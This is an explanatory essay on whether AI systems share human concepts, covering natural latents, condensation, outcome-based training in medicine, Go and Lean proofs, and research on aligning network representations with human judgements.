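Suppose Bob has examined the coin under a microscope and knows that its bias is exactly 0.7. Alice expects the second batch to resemble the first, whereas Bob expects about 700 heads in the second batch regardless of the first. For him the batches are independent, so he needs no latent variable to connect them, and nothing in his model has to vary with the bias. The second step of the proof therefore fails. Bob can still easily tell Alice the bias here, but the theorem no longer guarantees that he can.

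In the discussion under the online version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their results do not always hold when the observers agree only approximately, although a version based on the lengths of computer programs partly avoids the problem. One reader pointed out that if a general result covered approximate agreement, a superintelligent system that predicted some part of the world only slightly better than people do would need rough equivalents of our concepts for that part. There would be no such assurance where the system predicted much better than people, and those are the areas where people would most want its help.

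The observers must also divide up their observations in the same way. Suppose Bob records the first batch normally, but for the second he notes only whether each flip matched the corresponding flip in the first. He has the same information as Alice. But if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a head in the first batch has a 70% chance of a match and a tail only 30%. His two records are therefore not independent even when he knows the bias, so the bias does not mediate between them.

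Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, criticised Wentworth's earlier work partly because its definitions depended on such choices. Wentworth replied that the world supplies a division, since causes mostly act locally and sensors occupy particular places. This reply handles Bob's strange notebook well, but it works less well for some standard descriptions in physics. Physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from all the particles. The critics also objected that the main theorems covered only infinite systems, that there were few experiments, and that the theory left out how a mind encodes its summaries. The 2025 theorem applies to finite systems but does not cover encoding.

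### "Tree", "money" and "fair"

Coin flips suit the theory unusually well, so it is worth trying some ordinary words.

For the concept "tree", the two batches could be two forests. Either forest shows that trees have woody trunks, branches and roots, so these features are redundant. By contrast, a reader of *Natural Latents: The Math* suggested that a good method should find no common concept in a pile of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. "Tree" satisfies mediation less easily. If both forests contain oaks, they also share acorns, lobed leaves and much of their DNA, and knowing only that both consist of trees does not explain those similarities. "Oak" satisfies mediation better, because "tree" covers many groups of plants that evolved woody trunks separately.

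But the theorem requires only that the concept we want to recover be redundant and that the other observer's variables mediate. So an observer who can fully account for the similarities between the forests must have enough information to work out the features of trees, even if they think in terms of species or genes.

"Money" passes in much the same way. The markets in two towns both show that people accept the same notes for goods, and roughly what the notes will buy. A system that predicts only the chemistry of paper does not need the concept. But if a system predicts shoppers' behavior as well as we do and explains why the two markets are alike, it must be able to recover the concept.

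For "fair", suppose we ask two large groups from one community to judge several hundred ways of dividing an inheritance. The local standard is redundant because either group's answers reveal it. A system could learn this standard as it would any other fact about how these people judge. If the groups come from communities that disagree about whether the eldest child should get more, neither group's answers determine the other's standard. And if someone thinks a whole community can be wrong about fairness, the answers don't settle what that person means by the word. Another comment under *Natural Latents* makes the general point that people often care about things that data from ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

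### Condensation

Some features are common to all the trees in both forests, and others only to the oaks. A single natural latent does not record which features belong to which group. Condensation, a rival theory by Sam Eisenstat, is designed for such cases.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with an information desk. The clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to fetch as little text as possible. If there were one enormous notebook, the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every question. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat whatever the answers had in common. The clerk fetches the least text by recording shared information once and tagging it with exactly the questions it helps to answer.

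*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). Each word carries one bit about the topic and one bit about the choice within it. A question about the first two words needs three bits, one for the topic and one for each choice. If a clerk keeps each word in its own notebook, answering takes four bits because the topic appears twice. If the topic has its own notebook tagged with all three words, answering takes three, and every other question also takes as few bits as possible.

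A condensation is perfect when every combination of questions has the lowest possible cost. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same data must correspond. We can calculate the information tagged with any set of questions, together with everything tagged with those questions and others, from its counterpart in the other condensation. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which all the questions share one notebook and each also has a private one.

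Perfection is a demanding condition because it requires any single observation to reveal every concept tagged to it, as "cat" reveals that the topic is animals. Demski notes that some data cannot be condensed well at all, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) uses a picture of a tree to illustrate another difficulty. The tree's overall shape is relevant to many points in the picture, and the shape of one branch is relevant to fewer. The theory works best if an observer can infer the tree's shape with any one branch left out, which is reasonable for a twig but not for a branch that makes up a third of the tree. Eisenstat expects a looser match in some such cases, in which each of one observer's concepts can be calculated from a few of the other's.

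Kirchner also computed the condensation score for concepts extracted from small language models. The score ranked extraction methods sensibly on simple data, but Kirchner has not yet tested the theory's central claim that two good sets of concepts agree.

According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what observers have in common without assuming there is one correct way to describe the world. Demski adds that the mathematics does not yet reflect this difference, since it too identifies a correct set of concepts when a perfect condensation exists. However, that set depends on the questions, which somebody has to choose.

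### Which minds, and which concepts?

Observers with different goals may ask different questions. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical programs that can change the colours of a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, the other for making a white rim around a black centre. If both programs must be short, the first will probably divide the grid into halves and the second into rim and centre. Wentworth replied that narrow systems like these may use only some of the natural summaries. He expects different goals to matter less for systems with general abilities, and would count the hypothesis as false if such systems still failed to converge.

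Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, expects much less convergence. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. If the hypothesis fails, Wentworth thinks people could not reliably express goals or instructions in a powerful system's own terms, so he would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable.

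Yudkowsky's reply under the essay is less sweeping than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts to do with action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, where he includes human values. Another example is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, and a system that never experiences effort may have no equivalent. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether developers could direct an AI towards a goal even with a good translation available. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect current training methods to do this reliably either.

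To show what failure might look like, Wentworth describes an AI that simulates the world at the level of quantum fields. It could predict everything people do without using the concept of a person. The theorem allows such a system. A complete record of the fields mediates between any two batches of observations, just as Bob's complete record of the first batch did, so temperature and money are functions of it. But those functions might be too long for anyone to write down, and the system need not have a separate state for either concept.

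Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect better from real systems. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least the same information. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel before making predictions will therefore tend to compute natural latents where they exist. No buildable computer could simulate the quantum fields of a whole city, so this is a serious argument for concepts like temperature and money. The argument is weaker for Yudkowsky's last group, where it is unclear whether a natural latent exists.

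Lucius Bushnaq, in the same discussion, argued that a system good at predicting people would still need a concept of the values they profess. People use those values to describe themselves and to decide what to say, even when they fail to act on them. If so, the system would have a variable for what people call fair, as it would for money, because human behaviour contains evidence of both. Another participant objected that professed values are too incoherent to extend to unfamiliar circumstances. If that is right, an accurate model of those values would not settle what people would want in such circumstances.

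## The argument for learning from the world rather than from human judgement

If an accurate model of the world is likely to contain recoverable versions of many human concepts anyway, its builders have less reason to teach it those concepts through human judgements. Some researchers go further and argue that human judgements hold a model back. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

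1. People's judgements leave out information that affects how things turn out.
2. A model trained to match those judgements leaves it out too.
3. Researchers can often measure how things turn out.
4. They should therefore train models on measured outcomes instead of judgements.

The second premise follows from how training works. Suppose a network gives a number for each X-ray x, and training penalises the squared difference between this number and the label y. The answer with the lowest expected penalty is the average label for X-rays like that one:

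f(x) = E[y | x].

If the labels are radiologists' grades and radiologists ignore some feature, two X-rays that differ only in that feature get the same average grade, so an ideal network gives both the same answer. Random errors are less of a problem because they average out. Radiologists often disagree when they grade arthritic knees. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* reports reliability between graders of 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 would be perfect. A network that learns from thousands of grades could be more consistent than any one radiologist, but it would still ignore any feature that they all ignore.

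This applies to the network's answers. Its internal layers might still represent the ignored feature, but training on the grades does not encourage this.

### Knee pain

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, using signs such as a narrowed gap between the bones. The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* traces the scale to a group of white patients in the 1950s. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Many researchers had attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the cause could also have been something inside the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

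In 2021 Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested this with data from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. The participants had rated the pain in each knee, and the researchers trained a network to predict these ratings from about 25,000 X-rays. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other participants. The pain scale runs from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points worse each group's average score was than everyone else's.

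| Group | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same radiologist's grade | Gap at the same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Patients without a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43%. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade to decide which knees have severe arthritis, the share of Black patients' knees eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The 22% figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has tested whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

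The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network's score accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

The network was still a poor predictor of any one person's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar figure, 14%, but it used X-rays from the same American study, so it was not an independent replication. Its network flagged 404 of 710 painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. At a nearby threshold for pain, the network caught 62% of all painful knees and wrongly flagged 39% of the others.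 Neither team could say what its network was detecting.

That makes it risky to infer a cause. Slides on the National Academies website conclude that if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee. But in 2024 Hill and other colleagues used knee X-rays from the same study to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the trait than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dietary habits are not located in the knee, so the networks probably picked up differences in X-ray equipment or clinics that correlate with diet.

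Pierson's team had checked for shortcuts like this. Their network's score still predicted pain among patients of the same race or income level, and they found no sign that it depended on one recruitment site. These checks make a shortcut less likely, but to rule it out, someone would have to find the feature and show that it causes pain.

The case also complicates the contrast between learning from the world and learning from people, because pain is a human experience. In the terms of the checkerboard example, it is a percept, and the researchers measured it by asking patients, so they replaced radiologists' reports with patients' reports. The patients' reports are better evidence because patients feel the pain, while radiologists look at a picture of something that may cause it. Patients' ratings have faults too, since two people with the same pain may choose different numbers.

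### When the outcome is hard to measure

According to the same slides, hospitals have plenty of X-rays with radiologists' readings but far fewer with patients' own accounts of their pain. Researchers may therefore settle for an outcome that is easier to record. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that models predicted knee surgery best, with a median AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for worsening symptoms and 0.78 for visible deterioration. But whether someone has surgery depends partly on their access to care, which makes it an unreliable measure of the disease.

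A proxy is a quantity used in place of the one that matters, and a bad proxy can do more harm than a biased judge. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a widely used algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and others, that predicted patients' health costs to find those who needed extra care. Costs can be measured without human judgement. Yet at any given risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing help. Training it to predict costs more accurately would not have solved this.

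A better measurement can expose mistakes that human judges would miss. A CT scan shows the chest in cross-sections and reveals abnormalities that are hard to see on an ordinary X-ray. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites a comparison in which an X-ray algorithm detected 82.7% of abnormalities when judged against a consensus of people reading the X-rays. The same algorithm detected 69.6% when judged against CT scans, because the human readers had also missed many of the abnormalities it missed.

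### Features people can't see

It is hard to know what people have overlooked in medical images, so photographs of ordinary things provide a cleaner test of the first premise. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but in a way that makes a network give the wrong answer. Researchers had often treated these errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes affect patterns that people can't see but that really help to identify the object.

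They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Say that there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to point towards the right class, so that the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst small change δ that the rules allow:

E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

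Suppose that "has floppy ears" and some faint texture both average 0.6. If an imperceptible change can shift the ears feature by at most 0.1, that feature still averages 0.5 in the worst case. If the same change can shift the texture by 1, its average falls to −0.4, and it points to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors the ears, because both features are equally useful on unaltered photographs.

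To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified the photograph as a cat.
4. They relabelled it "cat", although people would still see a dog.
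5. They trained a new network from scratch on these altered photographs and their new labels.
6. They tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A person would learn almost nothing from this training set, since a picture labelled "cat" is about as likely to show a truck as a cat. But the new network recognised real cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
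|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the harder test, shown in the last row, the researchers gave every class a fixed replacement label, so that all dogs might become "cats" and all cats "trucks". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs cats, and would get almost everything wrong on ordinary photographs. It could do well only by relying on features that people don't notice.

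So human perception leaves out information that helps to predict the label. It is less certain that this information is about cats. The test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so a pattern that appears with cats in both might come from how people took or stored the pictures. As in Goodman's problem, a rule can fit every example so far and still fail on new ones.

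Later work has also narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. A person who ignores the bugs isn't missing anything in the data. People may also partly perceive some of the real features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

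Medical researchers know of many features that predict well for the wrong reason. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists networks that used a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that looks for drains will do well on old records but may miss patients who have not yet been treated. Another network could predict hip fractures from the identity of the scanner. Matching human judgement would protect against such mistakes, because a radiologist knows that a drain is not a disease. Researchers could instead keep the world as the target and test the network on patients from elsewhere. The 2026 review of knee studies found that only 27% had done so, and that 97% had trained on the same American dataset.

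### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a feature that did carry over to new hospitals. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. The X-ray and CT figures include tests on datasets that the networks had not trained on.

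The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it, but they never identified the feature responsible. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65, while the networks given the images scored above 0.95. Removing the brightest parts of the picture, which include bone, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the picture was nearly as good as the whole. The networks still worked after a filter had removed so much that people could no longer make out any anatomy.

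Later evidence is mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks could predict age and sex accurately in more than one institution. They predicted race much less well, and their performance did not carry over between institutions. The results suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. This suggests that the ability to predict race does not extend to all medical images, but it doesn't refute the X-ray results, because different scans contain different information.

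The label here, race, is a human category, which Gichoya and colleagues define as a social, political and legal construct. The networks therefore detected unidentified physical traces that correlate with how people classify themselves, not a biological division that radiologists had overlooked.

A network can also encode this information without being trained to. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, researchers can recover patients' demographic characteristics from the activations of radiology networks even where these characteristics have no direct clinical relevance. Training on a signal that contains a social bias could then teach the network to use them. Suppose a hospital trained a network to predict health costs from chest X-rays. If the hospital spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, a network that can detect race will predict costs more accurately by giving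 Black patients lower scores. Radiologists who can't tell a patient's race from the scan could not make this mistake, though they may make others.

### Learning by playing

The problem with proxies disappears when the rules define the outcome. In Go and chess, winning is the goal itself, and a computer can determine who has won. People invented the rules, but once they are set, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

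AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. It began with random moves and the rules, and learned as follows. For each position, a network gives a probability p(a) to every possible move a, and an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of how likely the player is to win. The program uses these numbers to guide a search through possible continuations, which devotes a share π(a) of its effort to each move. It plays the game to the end and records the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

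(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

The first part moves the estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's choices towards those that the search preferred.

Suppose experts regard a position as nearly lost, which we can write as −0.6 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A network trained to match their opinion incurs no penalty for an estimate of −0.6, so training won't change it. If a network with the same estimate is instead trained on the results of self-play, a win from that position gives a penalty of (1 + 0.6)² = 2.56. One win could be luck, but if the player keeps winning from similar positions, training will raise the estimate and correct the bias learned from the experts.

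AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games, and it predicted human experts' moves better but played worse. A program that chooses better moves than people will often choose different ones, just as a very accurate model can't score highly on error consistency. People may still be able to understand its ideas, and researchers have since taught chess grandmasters some ideas from a related program, AlphaZero.

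Even a perfect outcome signal only corrects mistakes in positions that a program reaches during training. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues beat KataGo, a Go program that trained by self-play and was stronger than the best humans. They trained an opponent to steer games towards large loops of stones, which KataGo badly misjudged. A human player then learned the trick and beat KataGo too. KataGo had rarely reached such positions in self-play, so it had not learned to evaluate them.

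### The "Era of Experience"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the lesson of these games applies more widely. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes his 2019 essay on what he called the "bitter lesson", in which he argued that researchers tend to build their own intuitions into programs, but that general methods with more computing power eventually win. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, apply this argument to language models. They credit human text and human preferences with the models' broad abilities, but predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience.

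Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a person rates an action before seeing its consequences. A rater may mark down a good strategy because it is unfamiliar, and a model trained on that rating will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton would instead reward an agent for measurable effects in its environment. They allow people to report those effects, such as whether a cake tasted good or how bad a headache is after taking a medicine. The knee study used this kind of signal. Distinguishing ratings made before an outcome from reports made after it is more useful here than distinguishing people from the world.

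Outcomes are harder to learn from in most of life than in Go. A Go program can play millions of games and learn the result of each within minutes. A doctor may wait ten years to find out whether a treatment worked, and can't see how the same patient would have done on a different one. Bad results can also be too harmful to learn from by trial and error. Where outcomes are slow, rare or dangerous, human judgement may be the best evidence available, partly because it draws on outcomes that earlier people experienced.

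### Proofs that no person has read

Mathematics offers quick and reliable outcomes for a much broader range of problems than a board game does. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against the basic rules of logic and accepts or rejects the proof. A model can therefore write a proof and learn from the result without anyone judging whether the argument sounds right.

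DeepMind trained AlphaProof in this way. According to Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze*, the company used its Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, produced many variations on them, and had AlphaProof try to prove or disprove each one. AlphaProof's score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. Silver and Sutton report that it still started from human work, seeing about a hundred thousand proofs written by people before generating a hundred million more.

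By late 2026, Lean was also checking results that no person could. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The next day the organisation that develops Lean reported that Lean had accepted the proof. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to be repeated in the others.

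Human judgement would be a poor substitute here even for shorter proofs. Terry Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians could once be recognised by their bad writing, but that AI's arguments look convincing whether or not they are right. A model trained to satisfy human readers could learn to be convincing without becoming more correct, whereas style doesn't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof.

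People still have to decide whether the statement in Lean is the one they meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a mistake here produces no error message, only a true theorem about something else. For example, Lean's natural numbers do not include negative numbers, and the language sets 3 − 5 to 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who forgot this could obtain a valid proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. For the Riemann hypothesis, at least, the statement is short. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how people wrote a formal version before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation, it is roughly

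if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

A mathematician can check this line and its definitions and leave the machine to check the 17 million lines. People now only have to state the question, but a model trained only on the machine's verdicts could not correct a mistake in the question.

### Questions without an outcome

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, or whether the proof helps people understand why it is true. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers by an AI model in October 2026, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and return to a science focused on human understanding. A model could learn to write more illuminating proofs, but it would need evidence about readers.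 Researchers might test whether students who read a proof can solve related problems afterwards, which is a better measure than asking them whether the proof was clear. This test still measures an effect on people, and somebody has to decide that solving related problems is what "understanding" should mean.

Questions of value depend on people more deeply. Suppose a model must recommend a fair way to divide an inheritance. Researchers could measure whether the heirs later go to court, or how satisfied they are after five years, and train the model on the results. But an heir who lost out may be too frightened to complain. The absence of a lawsuit doesn't refute the claim that the division was unfair, because that claim isn't a prediction about lawsuits. If the researchers then add the heir's fear to the measurements, they are using a judgement about fairness to choose which outcomes to measure.

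## The argument for giving models human concepts

People express their instructions and values in their own concepts, so a model that uses different concepts will sometimes misread them. For example, when people decide which outcomes make a division fair, a model has to interpret their concept of fairness before it can act on their decision. A model that shares human concepts should also need fewer examples to learn what people mean, and people should find its behaviour easier to predict. On this argument, builders should give models human concepts even where other concepts would capture the world equally well.

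*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that concept alignment, a match between a model's concepts and people's, has to come before any attempt to give the model human values. In one of its examples, an adult and a young child share juice. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The adult and the child may both want equal shares and still disagree about whether they have them. Discussing fairness won't help, because they disagree only because the child lacks the concept of volume.

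The example supports the claim about misreading but complicates the conclusion. The adult has the better concept and can still work out what the child means by "more", because the adult can also see the height of the juice. Pouring the juice into two identical glasses would satisfy them both. So a system needs access to the concepts of the people it works with, but it can keep more accurate ones too.

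Rane and colleagues doubt that translation is always this easy. Aristotle used "motion" for changes in quality as well as changes in place, and they argue that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian could not judge each other's claims about it. Still, historians of science learn to use both vocabularies.

Two speakers can also use the same word without sharing a concept. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and the pointing fits all three. A more practical example is the experimental Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rane and colleagues attribute her death to software that had no concept of someone crossing away from a crosswalk. In this case, the human concept of a pedestrian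 would have made the car's model of the road more accurate.

### Reading a person's wishes from their actions

Misreadings can also arise in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers what someone wants from what they do rather than what they say. Most such programs assume that the person knows how their surroundings work. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

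The researchers' remedy is to infer her preference, R, together with her mental map of the town, M:

P(R, M | route) ∝ P(route | R, M) × P(R, M)

Suppose that each preference is equally likely beforehand, that she is as likely to know about the door as not, and that she always goes to the place she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. The four combinations of preference and knowledge are then equally likely. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the one in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the door. The probability that she prefers the bakery falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas the first program would put it at 0. If she later visits a branch of the bakery on an open street, the only combination left is that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the door.

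Rane and colleagues tested this with simple mazes. In the hardest case, a simulated walker reached its preferred goal in one maze but went to the other goal in two, because its map left out the gaps in the walls. The program that inferred only the walker's preferences assigned high confidence to the wrong goal, while the one that also inferred its map identified the right one. Of 100 people shown the same routes, 70% identified the preferred goal in this case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. People evidently consider what others know about their surroundings, though they sometimes get it wrong.

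The successful program used both the true map and the walker's map, and treated the walker's map as information about the walker. In the coffee example, a system with both maps could also tell the woman about the door.

### Learning from a few examples

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) presented the first theory and first large test of the claim about learning. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist's experiment. The alchemist knows the materials well but would learn little, because he groups them differently from the chemist.

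In the theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a lizard or a fern?" The student interprets each answer using its own sense of which things are alike. If the two disagree on a share ε of such comparisons, each answer carries at most

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. The student then needs about 1/C answers for every one that a perfectly matched student would need.

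| Share of comparisons on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed for each useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees nine times out of ten does as well as one that disagrees once in ten, if it reverses its answers. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance, with high and low alignment both doing better than medium alignment.

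Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested how a vision network's representational alignment with people relates to how well it learns from few examples. They compared 491 networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements by 1,200 people. They measured alignment by correlating the networks' similarities with the human ratings, by correlating only the rank orders, and by counting how often a network and people agreed about which of two pictures was more like a third. The networks then learned to sort small photographs into 100 categories from 1 to 80 examples of each. On all three measures, the five most aligned networks learned best, and the five least aligned generally did better than the five closest to average alignment.

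The same pattern appeared on unaltered photographs chosen because they fool most networks. When alignment was measured by correlation with the ratings, the most aligned networks averaged 60% on these photographs, the moderately aligned ones 10% and the least aligned 31%. These averages don't account for differences in the networks' ordinary accuracy, but a weaker relationship remained after the researchers corrected for those differences.

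This only partly supports the theory. The theory places the bottom of the U where a network and people agree no more than they would by chance, but the test instead placed the middle at the average of the 491 networks. The left side of the U may also be partly due to particular network designs. All the networks in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, perhaps because of their training. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures in the human ratings.

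The theory also doesn't cover whether the teacher is right. If the alchemist gave the lesson, a student who shared his categories would learn faster than a modern chemist, but would learn a false theory. Sucholutsky and Griffiths accept that in fields such as protein folding, where human categories don't help, a model should match the laws of the system instead.

### Fitting networks to human judgements

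Comparing existing networks can't show whether a human-like arrangement causes better learning, because good training might produce both. A better test is to change how one network arranges things and see what happens. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this with several networks:

1. They began with 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. Each person saw three pictures of objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the odd one out.
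2. From these choices, a statistical model estimated how likely people were to choose each picture in a set of three, so that close decisions would not look like unanimous ones.
3. The researchers took SigLIP, a network that had learned from captioned images, and left its parameters unchanged. They multiplied its final activation for each picture, x, by a table of weights and added a constant: x′ = Wx + b. They tuned W and b until the similarities between the new lists of numbers predicted the human probabilities. This version of SigLIP became the teacher.
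4. Using the teacher, they sorted about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher supplied the probabilities for every set.
5. They adjusted the parameters of other networks, the students, until their similarities gave nearly the same probabilities. A penalty discouraged the students from moving far from their original parameters.

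The rule that turns similarities into probabilities is simple. If s₁₂ is the similarity of the first two pictures, the probability that they form the closest pair, which makes the third the odd one out, is

e^(s₁₂) / (e^(s₁₂) + e^(s₁₃) + e^(s₂₃)).

With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the three probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

Tuning W and b raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44% to 62%. Guessing would give 33%, and the practical limit is about 67% because people disagree with each other.

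The student networks changed most in how they arranged broad categories. One had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures. Afterwards it placed them near other animals, so a user who labelled one picture of a lizard "animal" could expect it to apply the label to a dog rather than a fern. The researchers tested four networks on ten collections of pictures, with one example per category to learn from, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. Every student also improved on the photographs that most networks misclassify, by as much as 9.5 percentage points.

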